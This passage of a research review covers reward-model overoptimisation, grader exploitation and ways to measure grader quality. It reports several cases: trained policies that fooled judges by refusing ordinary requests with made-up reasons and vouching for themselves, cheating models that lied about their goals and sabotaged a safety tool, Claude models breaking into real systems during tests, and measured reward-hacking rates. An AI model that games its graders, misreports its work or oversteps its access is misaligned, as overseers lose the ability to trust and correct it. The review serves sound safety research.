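reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

In both formulas, α determines how much the policy gains early on, and β determines how much the grader's errors then reduce quality. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the best-of-n gain is *d* − 0.1*d*². Its slope is 1 − 0.2*d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = 5.

| *d* | KL divergence | Number of answers to pick from | Gold-standard gain |
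|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | About 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Nobody could sample enough answers to reach that peak, so a grader this good would be safe to use with best-of-n. But the peak comes at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so doubling β to 0.2 halves both. The gain then peaks at 1.25, when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 answers, and sampling more would give worse results.

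The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 and falls back to zero at *d* = 7.4. The constants aren't comparable between the two formulas, because reinforcement learning has to move the policy much further for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. On average, half of any increase in the score is then real. Such noise shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so something else must cause the decline. They explain the decline by a shift in the policy's answers, which become unlike those the grader learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the grader will keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves the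 answers.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the grader more than one with 1.2 billion, and their performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### What later work changed

These results are now mostly of historical interest. They come from GPT-3-era models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate their graders.

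Methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. The rise and fall in quality is clear, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well.

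The 2022 experiments also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an approximate limit:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln *M*)

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons in the grader's training data. (The full formula reduces *M* to allow for comparisons that are irrelevant to a given prompt.) Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, moving the policy further can't help, because the grader provides no more information. Increasing *M* from 1,000 to a million doubles ln *M*, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the limit by only 41%.

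Aouad and colleagues used a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller graders. The best gain closely followed the predicted curve, the square root of ln *M*, although ln *M* itself fitted almost as well for the smallest grader. The team only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so nobody yet knows whether the law holds when the policy itself is trained.

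### Policies that deceived the gold standard

All of these experiments assume that the policy can't fool the gold standard. When Liu and colleagues at Meta repeated the 2022 design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and with graders they had trained to imitate it, the policy fooled gpt-oss-120b.

They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 updates. With graders that gave only a score, most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. A bigger grader raised the peak score from gpt-oss-120b and delayed the collapse, but even a grader with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it.

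With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then sharply. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick in all of them. The policy declined an ordinary request, made up a reason for declining, and vouched for its own answer. The gold standard gave these outputs high marks even though they didn't help the user.

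The grading instructions already warned against outputs written to manipulate the grader. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The benchmark uses different prompts and a different grading format from the training run. One of the two Llama policies below learned from a grader that scored answers one at a time, and the other from a grader that compared them in pairs.

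| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning grader | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise reasoning grader | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |

A small model from 2024 thus nearly matched o3, one of the strongest models of 2025. The policy trained against the pairwise grader did this partly by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked down the other answer for missing them. The policies built on Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark, so not every training run produces such an effective trick.

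Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was essential to preventing ordinary reward hacking. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader trained without that reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often as one trained with it, but policies trained with the first grader showed ordinary reward hacking. The same happened with a 14-billion-parameter grader that had rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b but gave only scores, even though this grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b most often of all. Graders that learned from short analyses were also easier to exploit than those that learned from long ones.

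Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning graders as more effective because the stated aim was a high score from the gold standard. A less flattering explanation is that a grader that reasons like gpt-oss-120b probably has the same blind spots, so the same answers fool both. In that case, the reasoning graders imitated the gold standard better but were no more robust. Rubric graders can also reward similar self-praise. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a science model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 when claims of compliance alone stopped earning credit.

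### High scores for empty answers

A grader can fail even when it is given the correct answer to compare against. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten superficial patterns, none of which contained an answer. The table gives false-positive rates for a set of general questions.

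| Grader | Average over ten patterns | Most successful pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Grader trained on extra negative examples, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column matters more for training, because a policy that finds the most successful pattern by chance will repeat it. Even a 4% acceptance rate can be too high. If the policy can solve only 2% of the hardest problems, an empty answer that the grader accepts 4% of the time earns, on average, twice the reward of an honest attempt.

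Extra training data fixed most of this problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. They left the ten test patterns out of the new data, so the graders had to generalise. False positives fell to zero or nearly zero on most tests, though a 32-billion-parameter version still accepted one pattern about 5% of the time on a second set of questions. The training did not make the graders too strict, and the smaller grader still agreed closely with human judgements.

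Asking a grader to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several attempts, was not a reliable defence and sometimes made things worse. Leaving the question out of the grading prompt, so that the grader saw only the two answers, helped a good deal. The new negative examples target one known weakness, so they wouldn't necessarily protect a grader from a fluent, detailed answer like those in the Meta experiment. Developers can write negative examples only for tricks that somebody has noticed.

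### Limiting how far the policy moves

The standard precaution is a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. It changed how far the model moved but didn't improve quality at a given distance, though they noted that other training settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, the largest 100 times the smallest, and found similar reward hacking with all of them.

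KL divergence is also a crude measure of change. A policy can alter its style a great deal without affecting the reward, or learn one small trick that raises the reward while barely increasing the divergence.

Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several separately trained graders score each answer and the reward is their average or lowest score. Suppose an answer deserves 6, and two graders give it 6 but a third mistakenly gives it 9. The average is 7 and the lowest score is 6, so the mistake raises the reward by little or nothing. If all three give it 9, the ensemble doesn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models from different families can also share a weakness, as in the Arena-Hard results. An ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, would still have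 accepted the trick used there.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different kind of limit. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, because true quality seldom jumps like that. They argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak of this kind, such as a format that makes the grader accept a wrong answer. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers the policy towards places where the score changes gently:

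objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find parameter changes that would make the slope gentler. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't restrict how far the policy moves from the original model.

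In one example, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned primary-school maths from a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that had the right answers. Without the new penalty, the gradient suddenly grew, the policy started exploiting the grader and its true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. The new penalty also beat a KL penalty in training on human preferences, as judged by a GPT model, and stopped policies from focusing on format in maths.

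This is promising, but the examples are small, and the theory behind the method assumes outputs that vary continuously, which text doesn't. Ackermann and colleagues also say they haven't shown that the method prevents a policy from settling in a region where the grader is wrong but its score is steady. The policy in the Meta experiment may have settled in such a region, since its trick worked on many prompts and kept working when the grading instructions changed.

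### Refreshing the grader

A developer can retrain the grader on the policy's latest answers instead of restraining the policy. The 2022 curves give a rough idea of the benefit. If a developer splits the training into *k* equal stages, with a new grader for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 5, which is well past the peak for a single grader, one grader would give a gain of 0.98 and four in succession would give 4.44. This assumes that every new grader is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

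*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested refreshing on two tasks without answer keys. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The everyday grader was a copy of the weak model being trained.

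They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the expert's ratings by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, then measured what share of them was achieved by methods that needed fewer expert judgements.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
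|---|---|---|
| Weak grader alone | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with refreshed rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fresh critiques, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fresh critiques, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The weak graders did worse than the first row suggests. Overoptimisation began within a few hundred updates, and the researchers used the expert to find the best point in training before then. A developer without an expert might have trained past that point.

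In the rubric method, the expert model wrote guidance for the weak grader after reading some of the policy's answers and both its own and the weak grader's assessments of them. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three that brought the weak grader closest to the expert. After every 50 updates, they had the expert grade 100 answers and generated new rubrics if quality had dropped. The first set of rubrics helped the story writer, but later sets added little. For Haiku 4.5, the procedure did no better than the weak grader with its original instructions. Showing the weak grader examples of the expert's work was also mostly ineffective, though giving it separate examples for each story prompt recovered about 35%.

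Fine-tuning the weak grader worked much better. The expert wrote detailed critiques of the policy's answers, and the researchers trained the grader to reproduce them. They repeated this with fresh answers every few hundred updates. In the version that used the fewest critiques for the research plans, the grader learned from 3,000 at the start and another 1,500 every 250 updates, and the policy still recovered the full gain.

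The expert's written critiques made the grader harder to exploit. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as many examples as in the most expensive version, the policy began exploiting it within 200 updates of every refresh. Training it on the critiques alone did no harm. A score of 60 doesn't identify what was wrong with a story, so the grader can match the score using clues, such as length, that stop working once the policy learns to produce them.

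These are the best results so far for any remedy, but they come from only two tasks, with each method run once or twice. Human experts would also be expensive, because ten times fewer than 100,000 is still about 10,000 critiques, or 5,000 hours of work at half an hour each. A more basic problem is that the expert was a language model, Claude Opus. Recovering 100% means scoring as well with Opus as a policy trained directly on its scores did, and the Meta experiment shows that a policy can score well with a strong model without doing good work.

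### Effects on other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit graders may also misbehave outside training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to lie about its goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

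Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was allowed reduced the damage. Strict instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour worse. The proposed explanation is that a model learns how to cheat in both cases, but learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules only when it cheats against instructions.

The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access.

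Anthropic then trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed environments it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues call the resulting model Hacker-Opus in *training a misaligned reward seeker*. The starting model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in their tests, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the real incidents.

The misbehaviour spread less widely than in the 2025 experiment. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker-Opus was no worse than ordinary Opus on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

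It isn't clear why the two experiments differ. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat cheating as part of passing its training, which would leave its general character intact. That would be somewhat reassuring, but much of the work companies give AI agents also comes with automatic checks, such as software tests, which an agent could easily mistake for a grader.

Training a model to have good values doesn't solve the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave gpt-oss-20b this kind of character training, but it still learned to cheat when they then trained it on programming tasks with exploitable tests. MIRI's September 2026 review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that individual exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, and that models often reason explicitly about how to fool the grader.

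Some of the newest models cheat much less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could get credit without doing the task. The rates below come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column assumes that opportunities to cheat are independent of one another.

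| Model | Rate of reward hacking | Chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost 100% |

Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. The large differences between companies suggest that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking. But if other models resemble Hacker-Opus, these rates depend heavily on whether the model thinks it is being graded, and may not hold in work where it sees no sign of a grader.

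## How can a developer tell whether a grader is good enough for training?

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of answers that people or trusted checks have already sorted into good and bad, and count how often it prefers the good ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. JudgeBench also uses pairs, with one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard question.

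| Grader (2025 scores) | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% |

The average also covers safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On that last kind of question, a grader has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise a policy could learn to say "red" every time. Scores have risen since, and *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.2% for the best single model.

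### What benchmark scores predict

A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it will perform in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with how well they selected answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. A model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

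The scores predict the results of training much less well. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Graders with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the policy's average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring graders hardly helped, because they had started from a different model than the policy had, even though different organisations had made both starting models from Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top grader instead of using the grader itself.

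Other results also show that a high score guarantees little. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top graders, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained. Feng and colleagues used the Skywork grader from the table to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, fell from 60.5% to 11.3%, even though the grader and policy came from the same base model. Accuracy also fell, to 42.4%, when a program graded the maths by comparing final answers, so the grader wasn't the only cause.

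### Choosing a grader for each question

The Skywork model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but is 12 points worse at maths, so it makes sense to use different graders for different questions. In RLAR, GPT-5 reads each question and picks a grader from a library. If none is suitable, GPT-5 searches Hugging Face for a reward model or writes a program to check the answer. The system tests each new grader before adding it to the library.

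On RewardBench 2, routing questions between reward models scored 90.4%, compared with 87.4% for an ensemble that combined their scores. In training, the full RLAR system raised the Llama policy's GSM8K accuracy to 73.6%. Having GPT-5 grade every answer did nearly as well, at 72.0%, but used about five times as many GPT-5 tokens. Some of RLAR's success in training probably comes from its checking programs, so it isn't clear how much the routing contributed.

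### Why an accurate grader can teach poorly

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, and two graders score them:

| Answer | True quality | Cautious grader | Bold grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5.2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5.1 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 5.0 | 3 |
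| D | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | 11.25 | 0.0125 | 11.25 |

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to the distance of its score from the mean. The improvement in true quality is then proportional to the average of this product:

(grader's score − grader's mean) × (true quality − mean quality)

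The average is 0.375 for the cautious grader and 9 for the bold one. The bold grader therefore improves the policy 24 times as fast at first, but it ranks B above A, so the policy will eventually learn to write B.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this spread the reward variance. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to 1 ÷ ∛variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes it ten times longer. Multiplying all the cautious grader's scores by 30 would solve its problem, so the researchers put graders on a common scale before comparing them. A grader can still have low variance on that scale if it separates fluent answers from gibberish but gives all the fluent ones nearly the same score. A policy that only writes fluent answers would learn very little from it.

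To test this, they used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. One grader ranked every pair exactly as the gold standard did, but with its scores squeezed together. The policy improved more slowly with this grader than with others that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true quality had these correlations with each measure of the graders:

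| Measure of the grader | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The experiment compared only a handful of graders, one of them deliberately extreme, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, when the policy has time to exploit a grader's mistakes. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best grader differed between policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

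Most of these experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would give the cautious grader's scores the same advantages as the true ones, but it would also enlarge any random errors in them. If the grader could give only whole numbers, all four answers would get a 5 and the policy would learn nothing.

### Tied scores and grading formats

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that get identical rewards, and the uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 54%. The group is not uniform, so the policy can still learn from it.

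They trained two small policies on medical and science questions, using rubrics and two graders, and changed one feature of the grading format at a time. A stronger model then marked the trained policies on four tests, which gave 16 comparisons for each change.

| Grading format | Comparisons in which it gave the best policy | Effect on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | Fewer in all eight settings |
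| Verdict before explanation, instead of after it or with none | 12 of 16 | No consistent effect |
| Judging all criteria in one call instead of separately | 6 of 16 | More in seven of eight settings |

The scores from 0 to 10 worked best with gpt-oss-20b, the stronger grader, producing the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. But they made that grader less accurate in all four settings the researchers checked. The finer scores seem to have helped the policies by separating answers that a true-or-false verdict would treat as equal.

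The advantage of giving the verdict first is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. That could explain why giving the verdict first beats giving the explanation first, but not why it beats giving no explanation, since an explanation written afterwards can't affect the verdict. That difference may come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, and many of the gaps in these experiments are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

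A high tie rate is only a rough warning that the policy will score worse. In the worst case, judging all the criteria together raised the tie rate from 26% to 64% and the uniform-group rate from 3% to 34%, but the policy's test scores fell by only one or two points. In another case, leaving out the explanation doubled the tie rate and barely changed the policy's scores.

Developers can also avoid uniform groups by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. For QED-Nano, Qu and colleagues removed problems that the starting model never solved and those it solved at least 70% of the time. With 16 attempts at each remaining problem, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt.

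### Comparing relative scores with an expert's

A better test for training is whether the grader and an expert agree on how far each of the policy's answers is above or below the average for its prompt (its advantage). Ye and Benton measure this with advantage correlation. For each prompt, they calculate the correlation between the grader's advantages and the expert's, then average these correlations across prompts.

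| Prompt | Expert's scores for three answers | Grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 8, 6, 4 |

The grader is three points too harsh on the first prompt and three points too generous on the second. If a developer pooled all six answers, the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's would be only 0.08. But the advantage correlation is 1, because advantages don't depend on how strict the grader is with a prompt as a whole.

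Correlation is the product used in the example of the cautious and bold graders, divided by the spread of each set of scores. The cautious grader has a correlation of 1 and the bold one 0.8. A high correlation means that the grader pushes the policy in the right direction, but the division removes the effect of spread, so a developer still has to check the spread of the grader's scores.

Advantage correlation only partly predicts training success. When Ye and Benton compared graders of the same kind, such as two rubrics written by the same method, the one with the higher correlation usually trained the better policy. The correlation was less reliable for comparing graders of different kinds. Graders whose prompts contained examples of the expert's work could have a high correlation, but policies exploited them sooner than they exploited rubrics. In some later rounds of training, the expert's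 scores fell although the correlation was still positive.

A grader's correlation with the expert's scores describes only the answers the policy writes at the time. It falls as training changes those answers, and falls faster for graders that are easier to exploit. The grader that learned from the expert's scores without critiques had a high correlation after each refresh but lost it within a few hundred updates. Developers therefore need to repeat the measurement during training. Each measurement takes about 1,000 expert scores, or 500 hours of expert time at half an hour per answer.

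### How many expert labels a judge can save

Developers also need expert labels to measure how good the trained policy is. They could use fewer by having a language model judge most of the answers and using a few expert labels to correct for its errors. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. Experts also mark 200 of these, and the judge's pass rate on those 200 is 5 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

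*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, however many verdicts it gives.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10 right ones. The 80 unflagged answers are then all right, and half of the 20 flagged answers are. The variance of the true marks is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance left after the judge's verdicts is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so the developer needs 56% as many as without the judge. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the figure is 51%, and it never drops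 below half when the two are equally accurate. If the judge's 10 mistakes are all wrong answers that it passes, it passes every answer, and the developer needs as many labels as without it.

A judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. The proof assumes that each answer is marked either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the standard correction method. In their tests on two benchmarks, right-or-wrong verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong judges marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B.

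Correcting for a judge's errors can be worth the effort, because uncorrected scores can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. Model X gets the same 80 right plus another 5, and model Y gets those 80 plus another 10. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong and the remaining wrong answers right, because those match its own. X scores 95 and Y scores 90, although Y is better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as correct.

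The factor-of-two limit applies to measuring a model, not to training one. It also doesn't hold when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be right more often than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

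## Which grader errors does the trained model inherit?

A grader's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how much harm the grader will do in training, because some errors only slow the policy's learning while others teach it a habit that carries over to new questions.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a grader accepts correct answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, and its mistakes are otherwise random. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, so correct answers earn *t* on average and wrong ones earn *f*. If a share *p* of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct, the mean reward is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The average distances from that mean are:

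correct answers: (1 − *p*) × (*t* − *f*)

wrong answers: −*p* × (*t* − *f*)

With a perfect grader, *t* − *f* is 1. An imperfect grader brings the average rewards for correct and wrong answers closer to the mean by the same factor, but correct answers still earn more than the mean and wrong ones less as long as *t* is greater than *f*. If *t* is 0.9, *f* is 0.3 and half the answers are correct, correct answers earn on average 0.3 more than the mean and wrong ones 0.3 less, compared with 0.5 for a perfect grader. The policy still moves towards correct answers, but at about 60% of the speed.

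Real graders often accept correct answers much more often than wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, a gap of 0.90 between the two acceptance rates. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.50.

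But *f* is an average over all wrong answers, and training can change which wrong answers the policy writes. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of wrong answers in a certain style and 30% of the rest. The table uses a simple model of training. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by *e* to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Wrong, other styles | Wrong, favoured style | Average reward | *f* |
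|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the start, *t* − *f* is 0.53. Training removes the ordinary mistakes first, which raises accuracy, but most of the remaining wrong answers are in the favoured style. The grader's rules stay the same throughout, yet accuracy peaks around round 7, when *f* overtakes *t*, and then falls while the reward keeps rising.

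### Experiments with noisy rewards

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of *t* − *f* by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts to produce chosen values of *t* and *f*. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
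| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the formula predicts. The theory also predicts that a noisy run will eventually catch up with a clean one, but these runs stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to tell. The theory assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty of fixed strength, noise weakens the reward but not the pull back towards the original model, so it lowers the final accuracy too, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found.

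In the two rows with a gap of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When only 13% of answers are correct, a grader that rarely accepts anything produces rewards with a small standard deviation, and dividing by that small number enlarges the advantage of the few accepted answers.

Some models tolerate much more reward noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although correct answers were still more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones (*t* − *f* = 0.4).

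Another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same maths test when trained with completely random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. It gained 29.1 points with true rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Another is that the training algorithm amplified useful habits the model already had. Under either explanation, evidence from Qwen models calls for some caution, and 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

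A wrong answer key is often less harmful than a flipped reward because most wrong answers still get no reward, as with a mistaken majority vote. This may be why Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen could tolerate up to 70% wrong labels in maths and science, though Llama got worse at 50%. A wrong key is more harmful if it contains a mistake that the policy already tends to make.

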